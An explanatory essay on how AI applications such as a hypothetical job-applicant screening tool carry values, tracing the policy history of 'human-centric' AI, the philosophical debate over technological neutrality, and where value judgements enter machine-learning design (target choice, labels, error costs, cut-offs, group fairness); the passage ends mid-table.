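# Values in AI applications and the conflict of human-centric standards between cultures and countries

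## What "value-laden" and "human-centric" mean

An AI application is an artificial intelligence system put to a particular use, such as screening job applicants, scoring loan requests or suggesting a diagnosis. Many researchers and policymakers hold that every such application is value-laden, because whoever builds one has to decide what counts as a good result, and for whom. Since about 2018, governments and international bodies have called for "human-centric" AI, meaning AI that serves people's interests, rights or welfare. They do not all have the same people or interests in mind, so a company that sells one application in several countries may have to meet differing standards.

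A hypothetical company sells an ordinary tool for screening job applicants to employers in Germany, Japan and the United States. The tool compares each application with the job description and with records of earlier hires, then scores the applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter opens the ranked list and invites the top twenty to an interview. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, lists employment among the uses of AI that are sensitive for human rights, alongside policing, welfare and health care.

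### The basic terms

A *value* is something that people hold to be good, right or important and that guides their choices. An employer who values loyalty, for example, will tend to favour an applicant who stayed ten years in one job. Common examples of values are justice, privacy, autonomy and respect, all of which appear in the World Economic Forum's white paper *AI Value Alignment* (2024). The paper separates values from operational attributes like robustness, which concern how well a system works, and criticises AI guidelines because they tend to mix the two. The distinction matters because a screening tool can rank applicants with perfect reliability by a criterion that no employer ought to use.

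Something is *value-laden* if it favours some view of what is good, right or important, and *value-neutral* if it favours none. A ranking of applicants would be value-neutral if it favoured no view of what makes a good employee. Calling something value-laden is not a criticism, since a large-type option for people with poor sight also reflects a value and few would object to it. Philosophers disagree about whether a tool can carry values at all, and defenders of the value-neutrality thesis hold that we can judge only people and how they use tools.

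An application differs from the *model* inside it. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and one model can serve many purposes. The company in the example might rent a general language model that other customers use to draft advertisements, and turn it into an application by adding instructions, hiring records, a scoring scale and a screen for the recruiter. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, includes adapting existing models to specific tasks in the life of an AI system. This step introduces much of what matters to an applicant. For example, the finished tool has to handle a two-year career gap in some way, even though the rented model comes with no rule for it.

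*Culture* here means the habits, expectations and beliefs that members of a group learn from one another and largely share. For example, many German applicants still attach a photograph to their CV, while most American applicants do not. A *jurisdiction* is a territory or body of law with its own binding rules. One jurisdiction can sit inside another, so an employer in Berlin must follow both German and European Union law. Cultures and jurisdictions seldom share borders. Belgium has one national government and at least two large language communities, and French speakers live under the laws of dozens of states. A conflict between cultures can therefore arise within one country.

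A *law* is a rule that a state can enforce, such as a ban on rejecting applicants because of their religion. A *standard* is a written specification of how to build, manage or test something, and is voluntary unless a law or contract relies on it. For example, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) sets out how to design computer systems around people. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Some writers use the word "standard" more loosely. The OECD calls its Recommendation "the first intergovernmental standard on AI", although it consists of broad principles and advice to governments. A company can learn from the OECD text that it should respect fairness, but would look to a standard in the narrower sense for what to measure, what to record and when to test again.

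### Whom a standard may be centred on

The "human" in "human-centric" could be the user, the person affected, a community or the public as a whole. The difference matters a great deal for the screening tool, but hardly at all for a product such as a torch, where the buyer is also the person who needs the light.

The user is the recruiter. ISO defines a user as a "person who interacts with a system, product or service" and includes people who use its output, so a manager who reads only the final shortlist is also a user. A recruiter wants a short list quickly, on a clear screen, with few embarrassing mistakes, and a tool designed around those wishes is *user-centred*.

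The person affected is the applicant, who wants fair consideration, a reason if the answer is no, and a way to contest a mistake. Many applicants never touch the tool, because they email a CV and the employer feeds it in. Others type their details into a web page, which makes them users in ISO's sense, though they use only the form and the recruiter uses the ranking. The OECD's terms fit the case better. Its "stakeholders" are all those whom an AI system involves or affects, directly or indirectly, and its "AI actors" are the smaller group who play an active role in the system's life cycle. The applicant is a stakeholder but usually not an AI actor.

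The two can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them could do the job well, and the recruiter has time for 20 interviews. If all 20 people on the shortlist come from the capable 100, the recruiter has good reason to be pleased. The other 80 may have missed out narrowly, or by chance, or because the tool marks down anyone with a career gap. The recruiter's result is equally good in all three cases, but the third would be a serious wrong to a capable applicant who spent two years caring for a parent, and the recruiter would see no sign of it on the screen.

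A community is a group whose members share a language, a religion, a place or a way of life. Suppose that people from a linguistic minority write about themselves modestly, and that the tool gives modest applications low scores. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, which proves nothing, and the pattern appears only when someone compares results across the whole group. A good remedy, such as consulting the group before employers start to use the tool, may be one that no individual applicant could ask for. UNESCO says that no "human being or human community" should suffer harm or subordination at any stage of a system's life.

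The public includes people who will never apply for the job but still have an interest in whether capable people find work and whether employers obey the law. If most employers in a country used the same tool, they would all reject the same low-scoring applicants. The public would then pay for those applicants' benefits and lose their skills, even if the tool served every recruiter well. The public's interest can also conflict with the applicant's. Faster hiring, for example, may help the economy without helping an applicant the tool has rejected.

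Interests can conflict among the people the tool affects, as well as between them and the recruiter. To find out whether the tool disadvantages a religious minority, someone has to know which applicants belong to it. That knowledge helps the community, but an individual applicant may have good reason to keep their religion from an employer. A standard centred on the person affected might restrict the collection of such data, while one centred on the community might require it, and both could fairly be described as human-centric.

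### Where the phrase came from

"Human-centred" was a term in ergonomics, the study of how people and equipment work together, well before it was used in AI policy. ISO's *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems* (1999) describes human-centred design as an approach that "focuses specifically on making systems usable". A system was usable if the people operating it could reach their goals accurately, without wasted effort and with some satisfaction. The standard's German title began "Benutzer-orientierte Gestaltung", or user-oriented design, which describes its contents well.

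ISO replaced that standard in 2010 with ISO 9241-210, and confirmed the current 2019 edition in 2025. The newer standard gives "human-centred" a wider meaning. In a note to the definition, ISO explains that it prefers the term to "user-centred" because the document also deals with effects on people who are not typical users, though it admits that in practice people often treat the two as synonyms. Designers should now identify every relevant group, including those whom the system affects only indirectly. However, the evaluation that drives the design is still "user-centred", a word ISO says it chose because the evaluation takes the user's perspective. A company that followed the standard would therefore have to list applicants among its stakeholders, but might well listen mostly to recruiters during testing.

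In policy, by contrast, the phrase came from government documents about rights and social goals. An early example is a 2017 Japanese government science strategy, quoted in the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy 2019, which described a "human-centric society" that balances economic development with solving social problems and lets people live comfortable, high-quality lives. That passage concerned digital technology in general. In December 2018, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, called for a human-centric approach to AI in particular.

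The phrase spread quickly over the next few months. After receiving more than 500 comments on its draft, the expert group presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. The Commission also used the phrase in the title of its policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI issued those principles the same year. The OECD adopted its Recommendation in May, with a "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI" in the preamble. In June the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. These G20 AI Principles (2019) include the heading "Human-centered values and fairness".

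The OECD's current text, which its members revised in 2024, replaces that heading with a longer one about the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and "human-centred values" appears only in the sentence below it. UNESCO's member states adopted their Recommendation in November 2021, and it also uses the phrase sparingly, for AI in the courts. The Recommendation is based on human rights and dignity, but it also lists the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems as a value, so it does not put only human beings at the centre.

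In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch praised the rights that UNESCO gave to people affected by AI systems, and regretted that the European Commission's draft AI law lacked such language. The criticism concerned an early draft, but the Commission had by then championed human-centric AI for more than two years and still faced the complaint that it had left out the people affected.

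Some Europeans have regarded the idea as their own. DataEthics' *A human centric approach to AI*, a personal view from the day the EU guidelines appeared, presents the approach as the product of a specific cultural context, rooted in European data protection law and fundamental rights. That may be a fair account of what the phrase means in Brussels, but it is an incomplete history of the phrase, which the Japanese government was already using in 2017. It seems more likely that two governments arrived at the same words from different concerns, which would help explain why there is still so little agreement on what they mean.

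### How the problem arises

Building an application requires value judgements. Laws and standards settle some of these in advance, but they differ from place to place, and one product may be subject to all of them.

The company behind the screening tool has to decide whether a career gap lowers a score. It could leave that to its engineers, but one country might forbid the practice as unfair to parents, another might allow it if the employer gives each rejected applicant a reason, and a third might have no rule. Even if countries agreed on the underlying value, they could still disagree about how to apply it. The World Economic Forum points out that respect is a universal value, but people show it with a handshake in one place and by avoiding physical contact in another. In medicine, respecting a patient's autonomy can mean leaving the decision to the patient alone or involving the family.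 The Forum adds that people hold values as individuals, as organisations, as nations and globally, and that problems arise when developers align a system at one of these levels and then deploy it at another. A company does this if it teaches its tool to recognise a confident applicant in California and then sells it in Osaka.

Governments also compete over whose judgements are built into the AI that other countries use. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Creating a Single Vision for AI Across All the World's Borders* (2019), a report on a conference at the university, notes that no two countries had the same priorities for AI. Michael Kratsios, then Chief Technology Officer of the United States, told the audience that if American companies kept their lead, American values would underpin AI development around the world. On that view, every employer who buys the screening tool also gets the values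 of the country where it was made, and no foreign legislature has to approve them.

UNESCO also wants home standards to apply abroad, but for a different reason. In its Recommendation, it asks developers from countries with ethical standards for AI to follow them when exporting to countries that may have none, so that weaker protection abroad does not become an excuse. In the same sentence, it asks them to respect the importing country's laws, standards and practices. A company can do both as long as the two sets of rules are compatible. Where they conflict, UNESCO gives human rights precedence over local custom, but the employer who wants the career gap counted and the regulator who wants it ignored may each claim that human rights support their position.

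## Whether a tool can carry values

The idea that exporting a product also exports values assumes that a product can contain values, which defenders of the *value-neutrality thesis* deny. If they are right, "value-laden AI" is at best a loose way of talking about people, and regulators should judge employers and engineers rather than the software.

### The case for neutrality

The thesis has more supporters outside philosophy than inside it. Sybren Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who points out that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. The best-known version is the American gun lobby's slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. The fullest defence is "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", a chapter by the Virginia Tech philosopher Joseph Pitt in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), edited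 by Kroes and Verbeek.

Pitt claims that technological artefacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". He takes a value to be somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act, and a bridge cannot endorse anything. Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs the argument as follows: if values were in an artefact in any serious sense, we could find them by examining it; we cannot find them, so they are either absent or present only in a trivial sense.

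Pitt uses an imagined engineering drawing of a road bridge to show that we cannot find values in a tool. Anyone who says the bridge contains a value has to point to it. They might point to the figure for the height, but that is only a distance, and the drawing also gives the depth of the roadbed, which nobody takes for a value. The finished bridge is no more help, since it consists of bricks and pavement, and Pitt asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. The same challenge applies to the screening tool. Its code might take five points from anyone with a two-year career gap, but as arithmetic, that instruction is no different from the one that rounds the total to a whole number.

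Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would contain. The football stadium at Virginia Tech means prestige to the university's president, a possible career to the players and everything good about the university to the students. It is hard to see why the stadium itself would contain one group's values rather than another's. Finally, Pitt worries that people who blame machines will excuse their own conduct.

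*Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) describes a weaker version of the neutrality thesis, from the philosophers Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn. They compare a terrorist who presses a button and sets off a bomb with one who presses the button when there is no bomb in the suitcase. The bomb affects how we judge what happened, but it does not follow that the bomb itself has moral value. Pointing out that tools have large effects therefore does not refute the thesis. Someone can agree that the screening tool alters thousands of careers and still insist that only people's choices about it are good or bad.

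### Robert Moses's bridges

The most famous counterexample is a set of bridges on Long Island, New York. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses made the bridges over the island's parkways unusually low so that buses could not pass under them, which would keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport from reaching the beaches. Miller observes that a law with the same purpose would probably have met opposition, whereas few people notice the height of a bridge.

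The story may not be true. Winner relied on evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and the sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged that evidence in 1999. Moses may have had other reasons for the height, and it is unclear whether the bridges kept bus passengers from the beaches.

Heyndels argues that these doubts hardly matter, because the neutrality thesis is that artefacts *cannot* carry values, and an imaginary bridge would refute that as well as a real one. This is logically right, although Pitt would presumably reply that the racism of an imaginary bridge belongs entirely to its imaginary planner. The doubts matter more to anyone, such as a regulator, who has to find the values in an existing product. If scholars still disagree about why one well-documented man chose the height of a bridge, it will be hard to establish why a software team chose a cut-off score.

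The example also fails to separate motive from effect. Even if Moses only wanted to save concrete, bridges that stopped the buses would still have kept their passengers from the beach. Pitt's critics agree that artefacts can carry values but disagree about whether those values come from the motive or the effect.

### How a claim about values can be factual

Miller begins by replacing Pitt's definition. For Miller, a value is any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, by how much people want them or how things ought to be. It doesn't have to motivate anyone, since a person can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any. A basis for ranking could in principle be part of an object. The screening tool's scoring rule is a good candidate for such a basis because, unlike a rule that lists people alphabetically, it orders them by how much an employer should want them.

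Heyndels gives an independent reason to reject Pitt's definition, which matters because Pitt might object that Miller has simply picked a more convenient one. A person's act of endorsing fairness is different from fairness itself. People who ask whether a tool has values in it are asking about things like fairness, not about whether the tool endorses anything.

Miller then proposes a test called the Values-Principle. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. For example, some cities have public benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. If the bars have no other reasonable purpose, the bench meets the test, even though the value it embodies is not admirable.

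This answers Miller about the drawing of the bridge. The roadbed's depth has an ordinary engineering reason but, if Winner is right, the bridge's height does not. Asking why a feature is there is a normal kind of inquiry, and Winner's research started from wondering why the bridges were so low. Such inquiry involves interpretation, but so does physics. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's evidence for the electron would be little more than a report of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates. Sometimes designers write their values down. The design documents for one computer game, which teaches girls to program, list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values.

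Miller compares the stadium to money. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars only because people share the belief that it is, but its worth is still a fact that one person cannot change by disagreeing. In the same way, a flag can stand for a nation even if a few people read it differently.

Miller shows that a claim about values in a tool can be factual, in the sense that evidence counts for or against it. The test is narrow because it depends heavily on the absence of any other justification. A city council could say that the bars help old people to stand up. An employer could say that applicants with career gaps tend to leave sooner, and if that were true, the test would not settle whether the five-point penalty embodies values. Miller accepts that an artefact can fail the test and still embody values, as with an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. That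 feature served no purpose, but Miller thinks it may reveal what the makers tacitly assumed about their users.

### Values from design

In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) give more weight to the designer's purpose. They compare a sea dike with a knife. People cut bread with a knife, and bread helps to keep them healthy, but keeping people healthy is not what a knife is for. A dike is for protecting people from floods, and engineers design it to meet legal safety norms. Its function is hard to describe without mentioning a value. A hygrometer, which measures humidity, is more like the knife. A museum can use one to protect its paintings, but that is not what the instrument is for.

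Everyone agrees that tools are useful, so the dispute is over whether they also have *final* value, meaning value for their own sake. Something can have final value because of its relation to other things. A mother's wedding ring may matter to her child for its own sake, but only because it was hers. The values of artefacts are final in this way, because what makes something a dike is the purpose people built it for.

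According to Kroes and van de Poel, an artefact embodies a value if someone designed it for that value and, as a result, its designed properties can contribute to that value in suitable circumstances. If an engineer designs a pacemaker to save lives but it is more likely to kill the patient, it does not embody that value, and we have no reason to admire it even if we admire the engineer's intentions.

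They also distinguish between the value designers intend, the value the product embodies and the value people realise when they use it. A speed bump embodies traffic safety, even if someone puts one on a racing track to make the race harder. Neutralists often observe, correctly, that people can use the same object for good or ill, but this concerns only the value people realise.

Suppose the company designs its tool to consider career changers fairly, and the tool is able to do so. The tool then embodies fairness, even if an employer ignores its ranking. Now suppose the company only wants to save recruiters time, but the tool happens to put people who have cared for a relative at the bottom of the list. Nobody designed it to do that, so these conditions give no grounds for saying that it embodies unfairness. This is a serious gap in a theory that we might want to apply to AI.

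### Values from what a tool makes possible

In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Michael Klenk (2020) agrees that artefacts embody values but thinks we should not look for those values in the designer's intentions. Intentions are hard to discover. A designer might choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and we can't tell which from the finished object. Written records help, but relying on them means that two physically identical devices could embody different values if one engineer designed the first for one purpose and another copied it exactly for a different purpose. Members of a design team may also disagree. And nobody can change a past intention, although people keep finding new uses for old products, such as playing religious sermons on portable cassette players.

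These objections are strongest if an artefact can embody a value *only* when someone designed it for that value. Kroes and van de Poel say their conditions are sufficient but leave open whether they are necessary. They could therefore accept that an artefact can acquire values in other ways, but they would have to explain what those ways are.

Klenk's alternative uses the idea of an *affordance*, a term the psychologist James Gibson coined for what an environment offers a particular creature. A seat at an adult's knee height affords sitting to an adult but not to a small child. For Klenk, an artefact embodies a value if and only if it gives some set of people, in some conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose, regardless of what its designer intended. An AK-47 enables people to kill easily, and there is reason to oppose that, so the rifle is morally bad. The same is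 true of a rifle that a 3D printer makes on an uninhabited planet, where nobody will ever fire it.

Affordances depend on people and conditions, so it seems that one product can embody different values in different countries. The screening tool, for example, lets a recruiter reject hundreds of people without reading their applications. It would not allow this, or not so easily, in a country whose law required someone to read every application first.

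The main difficulty for the account is that objects afford so many actions. Klenk discusses a comic film in which a man spends many years murdering another with a spoon. A spoon therefore affords killing, and if every possible action counts, every object embodies a vast number of values. Tollon suggests grading affordances by their force, meaning how strongly an object invites or demands an action. An AK-47 invites killing more strongly than a small handgun does. Force can also come from a default setting. Tollon reports that when British employers began to enrol workers in pensions unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37%. A screening tool that opens on the top twenty names similarly steers a busy recruiter towards those candidates.

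Even with grading, Klenk's account also has trouble with harm that nobody wants, as does the account based on design. Klenk describes an affordance as making an outcome more likely if the user aims at it. This works well for the rifle, but a recruiter who has no wish to exclude carers, and does not know that the tool excludes them, is not exercising an ability to exclude them.

### Values from function

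Heyndels deals better with unwanted harm. On this view, Pitt wrongly treats an artefact as a mere lump of matter. Physics can describe a hammer's mass and shape, but not whether it is a bad hammer, because that depends on what hammers are for. Artefacts also have functions, and researchers regularly discover what they are. Historians try to establish what a planner wanted a bridge to do. Anthropologists may find that a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, even if nobody in the tribe intends it to.

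Heyndels distinguishes the function that the designer intended from the one that later users intend. Dynamite, for example, has killed many people, although by most accounts Alfred Nobel did not mean it to. If most people come to use an artefact for a better or worse purpose than its designer intended, the value it embodies can change, which answers one of Klenk's objections. An artefact can also contribute to a larger system without anyone intending it. The HP camera contributed to racial inequality in this way, and a screening tool that marks down carers would contribute to another kind of inequality.

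Showing that a tool carries a moral value takes more than identifying its function. A statistician can show that the tool lowers carers' chances, but calling this unfair is a moral judgement, and an employer who sees unbroken service as proof of commitment may not accept it. Heyndels relies on cases where the judgement is easy, such as a camera that fails to follow a black man's face, but countries disagree over the harder cases. The notion of an unintended function is also very broad, and Heyndels accepts that a water bottle on someone's desk presumably contributes to the global economy.

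Heyndels ultimately traces the values in artefacts to what people intend or culpably overlook, and holds those people responsible. Pitt could agree with much of this, but the two still disagree about whether examining a product and its effects can support a moral judgement about the product itself. Pitt's critics have the better case, because an auditor who found that the tool took points from carers for no good reason could reasonably call it unfair before learning anything about the people who wrote it.

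### Three readings of the claim

The claim that no AI application is value-neutral can mean at least three things. On the *historical* reading, people made value judgements when they built the application. On the *necessity* reading, they could not have built it without making some. On the *embodiment* reading, the finished application itself contains values, however people use it.

Pitt accepts the historical reading. Following the philosopher Richard Rudner, Pitt grants that people who act on incomplete evidence have to weigh how serious different mistakes would be, and that this makes engineers' decisions value-laden. A person can therefore hold that tools are neutral while accepting that values always influence how they are built.

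Rudner's point, now called *inductive risk*, also supports the necessity reading, because engineers never have complete evidence. The arguments about dikes, rifles and cameras do not support it. Engineers designed the dike for safety, but that does not show that every engineer has to design for some value.

Those arguments support the embodiment reading only for some artefacts. One good counterexample refutes the neutrality thesis that artefacts cannot embody values, but the word "no" in the slogan means that it is true only if every application embodies them. Kroes and van de Poel say explicitly that rejecting the thesis does not imply that all artefacts are value-laden, and Heyndels says the same. Klenk's account comes closer to including everything, but it also includes the spoon. The phrase "whatever anyone does with it" is also a problem, because Heyndels allows later use to change what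 an artefact embodies.

The embodiment reading is easier to defend for an AI application than for a hammer, because an application already has a particular use, such as screening job applicants. The neutralist's best examples are things with no settled purpose, which may include general language models. Heyndels notes that neutrality is much harder to defend once "technology" includes the people and organisations around the equipment. This is partly true by definition, since anyone who counts the use as part of the application also counts the values that come with that use.

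### Three hard cases

A chess engine looks for winning moves, and the rules of chess define a win. Its programmers still have some choices, such as how much risk the engine should take to avoid a draw. These are value judgements in Miller's broad sense, since they rank some results above others, but a draw doesn't wrong anyone. The historical reading is true of the engine, and the necessity reading probably is too. Saying that the engine embodies a *moral* value would be a stretch, although Klenk might point out that it helps people cheat in online games.

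A weather forecast is a better candidate for neutrality. If an application gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, a farmer and a wedding planner can each decide what to do about it, and the number favours neither of them. The forecast is much like the hygrometer. Value judgements went into it, since someone had to decide which places to cover and whether to forecast rain, pollen or frost, but they are difficult to find in the number. If the same application also sends storm warnings, its makers have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one storm, and the purpose of the warnings, like that of the dike, is safety. The same underlying model might produce both the forecast and the warning, but only the warning clearly embodies a value.

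Even a spam filter, which sounds purely technical, seems to embody values, though mostly minor ones, because one can hardly say what it is for without some view about which messages deserve attention. Its function is to remove unwanted mail, but one person may not want a charity appeal that another would read. Its makers also have to weigh the nuisance of ten advertisements against the loss of one job offer.

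The claim that no tool is value-neutral therefore holds on the historical reading and seems likely to hold on the necessity reading. It fails on the embodiment reading, at least for moral values, because the chess engine and the plain forecast are counterexamples. The screening tool is value-laden on all three readings, since its function includes a view of what makes a good employee.

### Whether the claim is trivial

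Pitt objects that if value judgements go into everything people make, they go into hammers too. Since all human decisions involve values, Pitt argues, saying that technology involves values is only saying that people make it.

Miller replies that technology lasts. The bridges Moses built stayed the same height while attitudes to race in America changed a great deal. The New York subway has many staircases and few lifts, and making it accessible to disabled people now would mean digging much of it up. The company could delete a five-point penalty from its software in an afternoon, but only if someone knew it was there. Miller describes old computer systems that organisations dare not replace because the people who understood them have left. In 2015 a single computer from the 1980s still controlled the air conditioning in nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and the schools occasionally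 called back the man who had programmed it as a high-school student.

The reply is sound, but it applies to some products much more than others, and bad software does not always last. It is probably better to accept that some value judgement lies behind every tool, and to argue that the claim is still useful because tools differ. They differ in how strongly they push people towards an action, which Tollon's idea of force begins to describe. They differ at least as much in which values they favour, whom they disadvantage and whether that person can do anything about it. A hammer's owner will notice at once if the handle is too thick for their hand, and can buy another. An applicant whom the screening tool marks down for a career gap did not choose the tool and may never learn that it exists.

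## Where value judgements enter an AI system

If a programmer writes a five-point penalty for career gaps into a screening tool, an auditor can find it by reading the code. Many screening tools have no such rule. Instead, engineers give a learning program thousands of past cases, and it picks out the features of an application that tend to go with a good result. The tool may then put carers at the bottom of the list even though nobody who built it considered them. That ranking still results from people's choices about what the tool should predict, which records it should learn from, how to count its mistakes, how high a score should earn an interview and who could overrule it.

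### What the tool predicts

An employer wants suitable people, but a program can only learn to predict something that someone has recorded. Engineers call what the program predicts the *target variable*. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. Personableness is hard to define and harder to measure, so the employer may use sales figures instead. The task of finding good employees then becomes predicting how much each applicant would sell.

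A company that builds a tool for screening job applicants could define a "suitable" applicant as someone similar to the people recruiters used to hire, someone likely to stay for two years, or someone likely to produce a lot. The first definition favours whatever recruiters happened to like. Selecting for tenure favours people who have no better job to go to, and counts against an excellent employee whom a rival hires away after a year. Selecting for output favours people who can work late, and output is easy to count for a salesperson but very hard to count for a nurse. Data cannot show which definition is right, because that depends on what an employer ought to want.

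Vendors often let their customers choose what a system predicts. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites of 18 companies that sold screening assessments in April 2019. Fifteen offered customizable assessments, and customers generally picked the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. The market has changed a great deal since then, but two employers could already buy the same product and get different ideas of a good employee. Raghavan and colleagues think nobody can define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on one, so they are reluctant to blame the vendors.

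*FairTargetSim* (2024) presents a simulator in which people build an imaginary hiring algorithm, and warns that one definition of a "good" employee may lead an employer to hire fewer people from some groups than another definition would. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) considers a company that treats rarely being late as the mark of a good employee, which would probably count against parents who take their children to school. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a real health care algorithm that was meant to find the sickest patients and offer them extra care. Its designers used the cost of each patient's treatment as a stand-in for sickness, although even a very ill patient costs little if they have trouble getting treatment. Using cost this way added to racial disparities in who got the extra care.

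A tool can also predict its target well when the target is objectionable. Passi and Barocas describe how American universities predict how large a discount would attract each applicant. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four smaller awards for richer students, who will then enrol and pay the rest of their fees. By one estimate, this earns the university an extra $240,000 over four years. More accurate predictions would make the practice more effective.

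Passi and Barocas also spent six months with a company's data science team and followed a project on car loans. The team and its colleagues negotiated the definition of the problem as they went along, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. Much of the definition depended on the data they had.

### Which records it learns from

Each past case needs a *label*, the recorded answer that the program should learn to predict. People roughly agree on which emails are spam, but the label "suitable" may come from a manager's performance review, and reviews can be biased against minorities. If managers underrate staff who speak with a foreign accent, the tool learns to give similar applicants low scores. It then does well when the company tests it against further reviews by the same managers. Passi and Barocas point out that if the same process produced the labels for training and for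 testing, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes. Somebody has to decide whether to trust the managers' reviews, because the tool's accuracy score only measures how closely it matches them.

Other labels are missing altogether, because an employer learns how people perform only if it hires them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied applications (nearly 90,000, according to MIT Sloan) for professional jobs at a large American company, which rejected roughly 95% of candidates at the first reading of their résumés. A tool that learns from the remaining 5% has the least information about the kinds of people the company used to turn away.

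Li and colleagues describe this as a choice between *exploitation* (selecting from groups with a proven record) and *exploration* (selecting from under-represented groups to learn how good they are). Ordinary hiring algorithms only exploit, so Li and colleagues built one that gives applicants credit for how well they might turn out. Exploration has an immediate downside for the employer but may benefit both the employer and later applicants. How much to explore is a value judgement. An employer that buys an ordinary tool does no exploration, probably without knowing that it had a choice.

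The company must also choose which data the tool may use. Six vendors in the study by Raghavan and colleagues analysed video interviews. Such analysis might show that the rhythm of a person's voice predicts performance, although no expert can explain why. Raghavan and colleagues doubt that such a pattern will last. Even if it did, an applicant might reasonably feel entitled to a job-related reason for the decision.

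### How to count mistakes

The tool can make the mistake of recommending an unsuitable applicant or missing a suitable one. The simplest measure of its performance is *accuracy*, the share of all applicants it classifies correctly, which treats both mistakes alike. If 100 out of 1,000 applicants could do the job, a tool that rejects everyone is 90% accurate even though it misses every suitable applicant.

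Most classic learning methods were designed to make as few mistakes as possible, regardless of kind. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, explain that this approach implicitly treats all mistakes as equally serious. That is clearly wrong in medicine, where missing a cancer is usually far worse than alarming a healthy patient. In hiring, it is less obvious which mistake is worse, and the recruiter and the applicant are likely to disagree.

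### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose the tool gives each applicant a probability *p* of being suitable. Inviting an unsuitable applicant costs *a*, missing a suitable one costs *b*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the recruiter invites the applicant, the chance of a mistake is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. If the recruiter rejects the applicant, the expected cost is *pb*. Inviting is at least as good as rejecting when

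(1 − *p*)*a* ≤ *pb*.

Adding *pa* to both sides gives *a* ≤ *p*(*a* + *b*), so the recruiter should invite the applicant when

*p* ≥ *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Ling and Sheng derive the rule this way from earlier work, chiefly Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Assuming that correct decisions carry no penalty is harmless, because *a* and *b* can stand for how much worse each mistake is than the correct decision.

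If one employer considers missing a suitable applicant four times as bad as wasting an interview, then *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and the cut-off is 0.2. If another considers wasting an interview four times as bad, the cut-off is 0.8. Given five applicants whose probabilities of being suitable are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the first employer interviews four and the second interviews one, even though both use the same model, trained on the same data, and could agree about every applicant's chances.

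The value judgement here is how many wasted interviews are as bad as one missed applicant. Elkan notes that costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness, as well as money. It also matters whose costs are counted. An employer with plenty of good applicants loses little by missing one, so *b* is small if only the employer's loss counts. The applicant may lose a career, so *b* is much larger if the applicant's loss counts too. Centring a tool on the recruiter or on the person affected therefore changes the value of *b* in its settings.

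The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, gives a bank loan example in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one. By the formula above, the bank should lend only if the chance of repayment is at least five in six. The documentation calls this a business cost, which does not include what a refusal costs the borrower.

If nobody chooses a cut-off, the software may apply a default. Ling and Sheng report that traditional methods use 0.5, which is correct only if both kinds of error are equally bad. An engineer who leaves that setting alone may have no opinion about which error is worse, but the employer still gets a policy that treats a wasted interview as exactly as bad as a missed applicant.

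The recruiter in the running example uses no fixed cut-off and invites the top twenty. If the twentieth applicant has a probability of 0.7, the result is the same as with a cut-off of 0.7, which would make sense if a wasted interview were more than twice as bad as a missed applicant. A cut-off this high may be partly justified, since an interview given to one person is not available for another. But the recruiter probably chose twenty because that many interviews fit into a week. If the next vacancy attracts weaker applicants, inviting twenty will imply a quite different weighting of wasted interviews against missed applicants.

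The formula also requires calibrated probabilities. Among applicants given a probability of 0.3, for example, about three in ten should turn out to be suitable. Elkan warns that one common method tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. A score from 0 to 100 may not be a probability at all, and a recruiter who treats it as one could set a cut-off that would be sensible for probabilities but results in a policy nobody intended.

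### Fairness between groups

Employers usually want a tool to be fair to different groups as well as useful overall. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 in the first group and 200 in the second are labelled suitable. The tool seems even-handed because, in both groups, 80% of its invitations go to suitable people and 80% of suitable people get an invitation.

| | First group | Second group |
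|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled suitable | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and invited | 400 | 160 |
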